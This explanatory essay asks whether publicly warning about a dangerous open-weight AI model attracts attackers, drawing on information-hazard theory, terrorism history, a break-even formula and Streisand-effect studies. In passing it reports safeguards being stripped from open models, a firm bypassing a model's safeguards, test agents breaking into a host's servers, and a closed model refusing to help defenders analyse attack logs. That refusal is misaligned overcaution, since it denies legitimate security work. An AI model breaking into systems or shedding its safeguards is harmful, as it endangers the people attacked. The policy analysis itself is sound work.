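# Do public warnings about a dangerous open AI model advertise it to attackers?

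## What is a dangerous open model, and who could be warned about it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they store what the model has learned. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so an open-weight model may not be open source, a distinction made in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, stays under its developer's control, and users can only exchange messages with it.

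A dangerous open model is an open-weight model that turns out, after release, to give real help with serious harm such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or sexual abuse imagery. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Whoever discovers such a danger can warn the public, tell a few chosen defenders in confidence, or say nothing. The choice is hard because attackers can read a public warning too, and drawing attention to something already public may bring it new users (an "attention hazard").

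### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the faulty one would have stayed on every machine that held a copy.

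The difference comes from where the model runs. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware and needs no internet connection, so its developer cannot shut it off, read a log of requests or close the user's account. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, and write that such models come with "no undo button".

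A host, meaning a website that stores models for others to download, can still delete its copy. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much less accessible, but the effect depends on how many other copies exist by then. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the private company 10a Labs, followed models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found that other people repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form so that it would run on an ordinary computer. The makers and repackagers are mostly different people. Only 24% of the makers also redistribute, and 10a Labs saw no sign of coordination between the two groups. Deleting the original therefore leaves the other copies in different accounts and formats, and partly on different hosts, even before anyone re-uploads anything in protest.

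After publication, anyone who wants to reduce the harm has to focus on people, either by limiting how many use the model or by making those who do less likely to succeed in causing harm. A warning might lower their chances of success but also lead more people to use the model.

### How many there are, and how capable

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The best-known figures on these altered models come from a security vendor, ThreatDown. Its *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counted 6,644 models labeled as having no safeguards on the largest public host, with over 22 million downloads in 30 days. The number of new ones rose from 75 a month in July 2025 to 822 a month in April 2026, then fell to about 600. The report's twelve monthly figures add up to 4,322, so about two thirds of the models were less than a year old.

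ThreatDown sells protection against the threat it is counting, and its report tells readers that they have six months to prepare. That is a reason for caution, though other counts land in the same region:

- WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story of May 2026, gave over 6,000 models under a single label, against about 600 in 2024.
- CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from later in the year, gave more than 8,000 for the same label.
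- 10a Labs, whose figures belong with the vendors', found 3,471 originals by early March 2026, or 12,360 repositories once copies, blends of several models and related datasets go in.

Academic counts are older and use other definitions. Sokhansanj's 2025 preprint, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models, but its definition includes base models, which developers publish before any safety training. One base model alone had over 19 million downloads, so a download total can change enormously with the definition. Together, the sources support little more than an estimate that there are several thousand models and that the number is growing fast.

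The download figure is weaker still, since the vendor is its only source. It averages about 3,300 downloads per model in a month, but it doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or used them in attacks. One user can download the same file many times, and some users have good reasons, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks that NPR's interviewees mentioned. 10a Labs examined 1,643 published applications built on such models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

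A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it is also good at something harmful. About 41% of the repositories 10a Labs counted hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that caused the most alarm in 2026, has 320 billion. Thousands of models lack safeguards and a handful are highly capable, and the worrying cases are the models in both groups.

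Governments have measured how far the most capable open models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the leading open models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall. The US estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3, was again about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

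A lag measured in months doesn't show how much results vary between tests. The same article reports two results for GLM-5.3 that are hard to reconcile. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. In simulations by the security firm Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical assessment. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Irregular sells security testing, so neither is disinterested. Still, GLM-5.3's result in Irregular's simulations was the best the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

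### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People who worry about a published model respond in four ways, and each can lead a stranger to search for the model by name.

A public warning is any statement, open to everyone, that a model or a class of models is dangerous. It can come from the model's developer, a competitor, a government institute or an independent researcher. GLM-5.3 drew warnings from the first three in under seven weeks. On 14 August 2026 its developer, Z.ai, warned that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills as a class, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity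 Gains*. CAISI, a government institute, published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September Anthropic named the model and called its safeguards lax in a post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

Z.ai's warning came with a product launch, and the company published scores showing that the model's results on one exploitation test had more than doubled. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. That ranking can give a hospital's security team a reason to patch its systems sooner, but someone looking for an attack tool can also use it to choose a model. The institutes now publish such assessments regularly. CAISI released a preliminary one on Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that AISI's comparison in July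 was the first it had made public.

The host usually carries out a removal, and may announce it or simply delete the page. In early October 2026 the largest host took down one model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations, while other models with similar claims stayed up. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, relayed this to Chinese-language readers on 12 November, drawing on reporting by the publication Transformer. Press exposure of this kind is a third kind of act, with a different author and purpose. A journalist typically wants readers to judge a host, an industry or a law, and has no particular system to defend.

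Quiet notification means warning chosen defenders in confidence, before or instead of warning the public. Mindgard, a security company, bypassed the safeguards of an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and told Moonshot. After hearing nothing back, by its own account, Mindgard published its findings, which CBS News reported. Either way, Moonshot could only have repaired the next version. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it used its systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai says that when it launched GLM-5.3, it was notifying the affected projects under embargo and only 53 of the findings were public. The notices concerned flaws in the projects' software, so they helped defenders without necessarily telling them anything about the model.

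Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a closed model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but Anthropic also announced the programme publicly. Quietly warning only a few defenders about a dangerous open model already in circulation leaves no public record if it works, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

A private warning can also become public without anyone planning it. In late April 2026, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated AI models without safeguards to members of the House of Representatives. Politico reported the event, and one member said in a video that the software was frightening and readily available. A month later, WXXI News reported the story to a national audience.

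The distinction matters for evidence as well as ethics. Suppose downloads of GLM-5.3 rose in late September. The weights had been out for about a month, CAISI had just published, Anthropic was about to publish, and the press was covering all of it. Nobody could tell from the download curve alone which of these caused the rise, or whether any did.

### Who is listening

The audience for a public warning falls into five groups. The first is attackers who already know about the model. They talk to each other. On one cybercrime forum, a user who asked how to get past a model's safeguards got a recommendation from another user, according to research by the security company Alice that NPR cited. These attackers wouldn't learn from a warning that the model exists, but an official ranking might persuade them that it is better than what they have.

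Other people have the intent and skill to do harm but don't know about the model and currently use something else. ThreatDown's survey of criminal AI services suggests that this group is not tiny. Most of the products it examined were wrappers around mainstream closed models, resold access to them, or frauds, so some criminals are paying for what a free model might give them. The survey did not count the customers, and this evidence again comes from a security vendor.

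People who are merely curious search for the model, look at its page, and perhaps download it and try it. They complicate measurement because counts of searches or downloads don't distinguish them from attackers. Some of them are probably not harmless. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the consortium that briefed the House members, worries that a model's eager encouragement could lead an isolated person step by step down a darker path.

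Other defenders can be identified and contacted directly. They include the maintainers of a widely used program, a DNA synthesis company, a model host, a health agency, and a CERT (a computer emergency response team, which receives reports of security problems and coordinates the response). If Z.ai's claim about 269 projects is true, it gives a rough idea of how many defenders one company can try to contact.

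Defenders who cannot be contacted by name are harder to count. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026. Z.ai had an interest in justifying the release, but the groups it named are the ones that would be missing from any confidential mailing list. In *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, ThreatDown gives a similar reason for publishing its research, which is that defenders who can see more are better prepared. ThreatDown profits from the attention, but it is still true that nobody can send a confidential warning to people whose names they do not have.

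One person can belong to more than one group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of a large model host during a test. The host's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with a closed commercial model, but it refused, so they switched to an open-weight model. A defender like that might read a warning about a capable open model and download it, raising the download count that an alarmed observer would cite as evidence of harm. All five groups can read a public warning, but its effect depends on who acts differently after reading it.

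## How could a warning help an attacker, and when is it still worth giving?

The weights of a dangerous open model are already public when someone warns about it, so a warning may seem to give attackers nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, explained why that doesn't follow. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He then sorted these hazards, partly by the kind of information that spreads:

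- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can be enough to make someone else try to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already "known".

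In these terms, published weights are a data hazard that the developer created on the day of release. A warning that leaves out methods adds no data. It may add an idea if an evaluator reports that a free model can now complete a kind of attack that people thought was beyond it, and naming the model draws attention to it.

There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary who wants the most effective one faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A defender who publicly draws attention to one danger shortens that search. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

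Open models fit this description fairly well. Testing each of 6,000 models without safeguards for an hour would take 250 days nonstop, though few attackers would search that way. They can sort models by downloads or ask on a forum, so a warning saves them much less time than that. It also gives them a measurement they can trust, which has some value in a market with many frauds.

Keeping quiet is also risky. Bostrom remarks that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it (a case of the Streisand effect).

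Bostrom catalogued these harms but wrote that he was not trying to determine how common or serious they are. Answering that question requires looking at cases.

### Zawahiri's message of April 1999

In late 2001 *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100. Thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, according to his account, which ArtsJournal (2004) relayed. The desktop held nearly a thousand text documents dating back to 1997.

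One of them was a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reprint it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri was reporting what he had learned from a book about biological and chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons despite their extreme danger, he wrote, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" through its frequent worries about how simply anyone could make them from materials that were easy to get.

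This is a very plain description of an attention hazard from the person it affected, but little came of it. In May 1999, Atif and Zawahiri started a programme code-named "Yogurt" with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe. He wrote back that he had failed to obtain either a harmful strain of the anthrax bacterium or the vaccine, and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

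Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with a bachelor's degree, then took over. The US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar. Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December. The programme never produced an attack, though a US commission concluded in 2005 that it had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated.

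Pita and Gunaratna give reasons to doubt that American warnings caused al-Qaeda's programme. The group already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) also attributes al-Qaeda's work on these weapons to a longstanding ambition. The warnings therefore cannot have created the ambition, but they may have steered it towards biological weapons, as Bostrom's search argument predicts.

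Accounts differ on what first caught al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri's "enemy" may have been William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. Tenet and Zawahiri could both be right, since a group can hear about a weapon from one source and learn from another how easy it is to make.

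One message can show that a senior terrorist believed his enemies' warnings had alerted his organisation, but not how often this happens, because nobody has collected the messages of all the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. Zawahiri was also seeking a colleague's support for a new project, which gave him a reason to stress how much the enemy feared it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states without qualification that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme, which is a stronger claim than the message supports.

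In a second case, Lewis and colleagues say that Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against the use of biological weapons, that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that this inspired the Japanese programme of the Second World War. The story centres on Ishii Shiro, the army doctor behind Unit 731, which tested biological weapons on prisoners. People said that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii that the weapons were useful. That is hearsay about one man's reasons, and he had other ways to form his view, including a two-year tour of American and European research facilities before the army approved his laboratory. The mechanism is plausible, since governments rarely ban a weapon they consider useless, but the Japanese case is weaker evidence than Zawahiri's message.

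### Few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones

Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of publicity depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few highly sophisticated groups and the dangerous fact is easy to discover, defenders can share it widely. The attackers probably know it already or will soon work it out, and other defenders may benefit. If the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even an easily discovered fact is risky, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

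A state hacking unit presumably tests every strong open model within days of release, so it learns almost nothing from a public warning. Someone with a grudge and little technical knowledge may never have heard of the model, but learning about it helps them only if they can use it. A model as large as GLM-5.3 needs far more hardware than most people own, so a warning about a small model reaches more people who could use it.

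Some writers worry more about the topic as a whole than about naming any particular model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, though its author stresses how uncertain this is. Most of those expected deaths come from an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the author's count. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the full estimate needs a chance about three times higher, or some much deadlier pandemics.

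The result depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and the author thinks that number could change if AI-enabled bioterrorism became a more salient idea. A few early incidents with heavy media coverage might make it spread as a meme, as mass shootings have in the United States. In a footnote, the author concedes that the post itself may make the idea more salient, but thinks public discussion is still worthwhile, though not obviously so. Leaving a model's name out of a warning would not reduce this risk.

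A commenter replied that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for film-plot terrorist attacks that would do great damage at low cost. The contest produced plenty of ideas, the commenter argued, yet terrorists who try to maximise damage hardly seem to exist. The author agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but said a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support the low probabilities in the estimate.

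The historical record so far mostly supports the commenter. Peter Bergen reviews it in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in CTC Sentinel (2026). American officials spent years after 2001 warning about terrorists with such weapons, and if drawing attention to them were enough to cause attacks, many deadly ones should have followed. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs, the Islamic State made weak mustard gas, and several plotters tried to make ricin, but these weapons killed few people or none. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. In Orlando in 2016, a man with semi-automatic weapons and no training from a terrorist group killed 49, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI blamed those letters on a US government biological weapons researcher.

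Bergen's explanation is that the barriers to entry were very high, and he thinks AI may lower them. He cites tests of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of the models gave real help with making or planning a mass-casualty attack. If he is right, the reassuring record is a poor guide to warnings about a capable open model. Past warnings attracted people who then failed for lack of skill, as Zawahiri's recruits did. If a model supplies some of that skill, people drawn to it by a warning might succeed.

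Attackers also learn about AI tools without official warnings. Bergen describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that knowledge of AI tools can spread from one militant group to another.

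### A break-even rule

A warning is worth giving if it prevents more harm than it adds by attracting attackers. Suppose that without a warning, N attackers would use the model, each would succeed with probability p, and each success would cause harm h on average. The expected harm is then N × p × h.

A warning changes two of these quantities. It adds newcomers, who take up the model only because of the warning and whose number is a fraction g of the original N. It also helps defenders, which lowers each attacker's chance of success by a fraction d. The expected harm becomes N(1 + g) × p(1 − d) × h. After dividing by the original harm, what remains is (1 + g)(1 − d). The warning reduces harm when this product is below 1, which happens when

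g < d / (1 − d).

The formula assumes that newcomers succeed as often as existing attackers. If they succeed only a fraction r as often, the limit on g rises from d / (1 − d) to d / (r(1 − d)). The table shows both limits, with r set to one fifth in the last column. All values here and in the examples that follow are illustrative, not measured.

| Defensive gain (d) | Limit on g if newcomers succeed as often | Limit on g if they succeed one fifth as often |
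|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 2% | about 10% |
| 0.05 | about 5% | about 26% |
| 0.10 | about 11% | about 56% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 125% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 500% |

With a defensive gain of 0.20, a warning can attract one newcomer for every four existing attackers before it does net harm. If most of the newcomers are incompetent, the number of attackers could more than double and the warning would still reduce harm. With a gain of 0.02, where defenders can do almost nothing with the information, one newcomer for every fifty existing attackers cancels the benefit.

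An estimate of g should count only the risk that each newcomer adds because of the warning. Someone who would have found the model a week later adds only a week of risk. If the period that matters is a year, and a person would have found the model after three months, the warning is responsible for a quarter of that person's year. Many newcomers will also have been attacking already with another tool, and for them the warning adds only the difference in risk between the two tools. Raw download counts therefore overstate g, and they also include defenders and people who are just curious.

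The size of the original group matters too. If a thousand criminals already use a model for fraud, a warning would have to attract 250 more to reach the 25% limit, but if four groups in the world are seriously trying to make a biological weapon with it, attracting one more group would reach the limit.

The model's weaknesses mostly make warnings look better than they are. It uses the same d for every attacker, but attackers can choose their targets. If well-run hospitals patch their systems and badly run ones don't, attackers can move on to the badly run ones, so the real gain is smaller than the share of hospitals that patched would suggest. The model also treats h as a constant. In biology, a rare pandemic may account for nearly all the expected harm, so a defence that stops many small attacks but not the pandemic hardly reduces the total. Newcomers can also arrive within hours of a warning,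 while defences may take months.

### Comparing a public warning with a quiet one

So far we have compared a public warning only with silence, but another alternative is to notify defenders quietly. Suppose quiet notification achieves a defensive gain of 0.15, because it misses everyone not on the list, and leaks bring in 2% more attackers. Expected harm then falls to 1.02 × 0.85, or 0.867 of what it would be under silence.

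A public warning reaches more defenders, so its assumed gain is 0.25. It reduces harm more than quiet notification only if (1 + g) × 0.75 < 0.867, which means g must be below about 15.6%. Compared with silence, it reduces harm as long as g is below about 33%. If g were 25%, for example, the public warning would cut harm by about 6%, but quiet notification would have cut it by about 13%.

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the defence confidential messages can reach. If they achieved a gain of 0.22, almost as much as the public warning, the limit on g would fall to about 6%. If they achieved only 0.05, it would rise to about 29%. Someone choosing between the two therefore first needs to know which defenders could act on the information and whether anyone can contact them.

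### When defenders gain from disclosure

Security researchers were arguing about this trade-off long before open-weight models existed. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) began with the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity and the soldiers' slogan that loose lips sink ships, which can't both be right in general. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each as low or high gives four combinations.

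In Swire's open source paradigm, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. In his military paradigm, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little. He calls the case where it helps both a lot "information sharing" and the case where it helps neither much "public domain". His two questions, about how much disclosure helps each side, correspond roughly to d and g. The difficult warnings fall under information sharing, where both are large.

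Swire also explains why a case falls where it does. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and easily. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can test it in private as often as they like, so its capabilities are unlikely to stay secret for long. Disclosure helps most, he argues, when there are many users, when the friendly ones can't be reached without alerting others, and when no chain of command can ensure that they put defences in place. Small software teams fit that description, but companies that synthesise DNA fit it poorly because they are few enough to contact one by one. The 2025 post on open-weight models argued that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the added biological risk at the capability level it discussed. If so, quietly notifying those companies could achieve much of the available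 risk reduction.

Swire concluded that there is no logical or necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list that people notice when someone steals their chair but often don't know when they've been hacked. He suggested that Swire consider not publishing the paper. Aitel's point matters for d, because a defender who can't detect attacks can't tell whether a warning has made them less successful.

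In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that lessons from software carry over to AI. They were writing about the publication of AI research, but most of the factors they considered also apply to warnings. On the attackers' side, they asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For an open model, these are people who can run it but wouldn't have picked it out without the warning.

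On the defenders' side, they ask whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. For a software flaw, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Publishing the flaw therefore often helps defenders, provided the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems for buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

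Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. To those who propose simply to "warn society" about such dangers, Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information too. In terms of the break-even rule, they are describing a warning with a small d.

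Their argument doesn't apply equally to every dangerous open model. When a model's main danger is that it finds flaws in software, d may be substantial, because defenders can still patch the flaws. When it clones voices or writes persuasive lies, d is probably small. Biology is a mixed case, and a warning there may help only slowly. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts thought the paper was useful, because it showed that vaccination alone would be insufficient and prompted work on drugs. Others thought it only described a danger. Lewis and colleagues hold that raising the alarm needs a stronger justification when the worst case threatens civilisation. Too much caution can also do harm, as when researchers withheld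 the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin and so limited who could work on a treatment.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This complicates the advice not to count newcomers who would have found the model anyway. An institution can fairly leave out those who would have found it through their own search or from other attackers, but not those who would have heard about it from the next institution to issue a warning.

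For example, GLM-5.3's developer, a competitor and a government institute all warned about the model, and each could have reasoned that its own warning would attract few new attackers. Suppose that four warnings each added 5% to the original number of attackers and together cut attackers' success rate by 15%. There would then be about 2% more successful attacks than if all four had kept silent (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02).

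## Does condemning or removing something make more people seek it?

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman and a picture website for $50 million over an aerial photograph that showed her house in Malibu. The photograph was one of 12,000 in a public archive documenting erosion along the Californian coast. The lawsuit led more people to look at it. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005. People now use it for almost any attempt at suppression that draws attention to its target, and Masnick has admitted that the term has taken on a meaning of its own.

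Streisand was harmed by people looking at the picture, but looking at a web page about a dangerous open model harms nobody. To do harm, a person has to look for the model, obtain a working copy and then misuse it, and some people drop out at each step. Attacks can therefore stay the same when searches rise, or increase without any visible change in searches. Outside AI, researchers have mostly measured how many people look for something or obtain it, because search engines and libraries keep records of both.

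A warning only publicises something, while a removal also takes it away, so any measurement after a removal mixes the two effects. Evidence about removals is therefore most useful for judging warnings when the thing was still easy to get afterwards.

### Why the famous cases mislead

News reports overrepresent failed attempts at suppression because successful ones go unnoticed. When France's intelligence agency allegedly asked an online encyclopaedia to remove part of an article, the request set off an international campaign and the article became the site's most-viewed page. Any organisations that quietly had material deleted that year would not have made the news. Someone who collected examples from the news would therefore find mainly failures and might conclude, as some scholars have, that censorship is futile. Examples of warnings are skewed in the same way, because journalists don't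 report that a government named a dangerous product and nobody went looking for it.

Studies can avoid this problem by starting from a list of attempts that doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) comes close to having such a list. It uses records from PEN America and the American Library Association, which track book bans in the United States, to identify 468 books that school districts or public libraries in 24 states had banned.

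Across all 468 books, library loans rose by less than 2% after a ban, an estimate that was only marginally significant. Loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by about 12%, while the estimate for the other 443 was about 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A study of only those 25 titles would have found an effect about seven times as large as a study of all 468.

Even the average for all 468 may be too high. School districts typically don't announce their bans, so some bans presumably never reached either organisation's list, and an unreported ban can't have led many people to borrow the book.

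The 25 titles differed from the rest mainly in how much publicity they got. They received about 50% more news articles a month and more than twice as many tweets. Libraries had banned each of them more than five times, often by itself. Most of the other books appeared only in mass bans of eight or more titles, where the attention was spread across all of them.

### More loans for banned books

The 12% figure comes from a library supplier's records of monthly loans in 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. For each of the 25 titles, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared loans in the four months before its first ban anywhere in the country with loans in the six months after. They then compared this change with that for 349 books on other subjects that had similar numbers of loans beforehand. Loans of the two groups had moved in parallel before the bans, which makes it more believable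 that the bans caused the later gap.

The estimated effect depends on how far news of a ban is assumed to travel. Treating the first big wave of bans, in October 2021, as publicity for all 25 titles everywhere lowers the estimate to about 9%. Assuming that each ban affected only the state where it happened raises it to about a third. The truth is probably in between, because loans also rose by about 11% in states with no bans, where readers could borrow the books as easily as before and only the publicity had changed.

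That makes the book bans a closer match for a warning about published weights than the word "ban" suggests. They also resemble one host deleting a model that others still offer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that their results don't show what would happen if the federal government banned a book nationwide.

Among the 25 titles, loans rose by roughly 25% when the author had written few earlier books and did not rise when the author was more established. Presumably most people who wanted a famous author's book already knew it existed. If so, a warning would probably do little to promote a model already at the top of the download charts, but might do a lot for an obscure one.

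Books that were prominent on Twitter also gained about 25%, while the others gained almost nothing. This result is less convincing because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues sorted the books by their tweets over the whole period, including the months after the bans. Some books may have attracted tweets because more people were reading them. The finding about authors doesn't have this weakness, since it uses the number of books each author had written before the ban.

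Records from Seattle's public library, which include borrowers' age groups, suggest that the publicity brought in new readers. Children there borrowed the banned books about 19% more after bans elsewhere in the country, and the clearest increase was among children who had not borrowed any book about race or gender identity in the first half of 2021. Newcomers like these are the relevant group for a dangerous model, but the evidence comes from one city and the comparison used only 24 banned titles.

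Loans may understate the demand, because a library can't lend more copies than it has. On Amazon, the books' sales rank number fell by about 41% relative to the comparison books, which means they sold better. A commercial tool converts this to a rise from 90 to 360 copies a month, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that they don't know how the tool works. Model downloads aren't limited by a stock of copies, so publicity could increase them by more than it increased library loans.

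There was no sign that the interest spread to other books by the same authors or to similar books. If the same were true of AI models, naming one model would send people to that model and not to its rivals. It may well not be, because a person who wants a particular novel will seldom accept another, while someone who wants a model without safeguards may be happy with any that works.

### Less attention for banned people

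Social media bans reduce the attention that banned people get online, at least after the first few weeks. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between January 2016 and September 2021. The bans affected 101 people, including the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones.

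They measured how often people searched for each person on Google and opened the person's Wikipedia page. Both measures also capture interest in people who moved to another social network, which counts of likes or posts on the original network would miss. The comparison group was people whom the companies had not yet banned but later did.

Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined, so a study covering only that month would have reported a Streisand effect. After 12 months, Google searches were 63% lower than the comparison group's trend would predict (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%), and Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%).

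Attention had already started to rise in the month before the ban, probably because companies tend to ban people just after they have done something outrageous. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used the third month before the ban as their baseline. They argue that a scandal can only add to later attention, so the bans must have reduced it by at least as much as they estimate. That is plausible but not certain, because someone can also lose a television show or a publisher over a scandal, and attention would then fall even without a ban.

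Attention fell after the bans even though the choice of cases should have favoured the Streisand effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found the bans through the titles of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, so these were bans people had noticed and discussed. They also left out anyone who was searched for too rarely to measure reliably.

It fell further for people who had been in the best-known third a year earlier. Together with the book-ban result, this suggests that something already famous is less prone to a Streisand effect, because many people already know about it. So neither result offers much reassurance about a model that almost nobody has heard of.

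One reason a ban reduces interest in a person but increases loans of a book is that a banned influencer loses the account he used to remind people that he exists, which a book never depended on. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that bans mainly reduce chance encounters with a person, and have less effect on people who deliberately go looking for him. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, its users moved to similar networks and their total activity stayed about the same. This fits the conjecture, since people who use a fringe network have usually chosen to be there.

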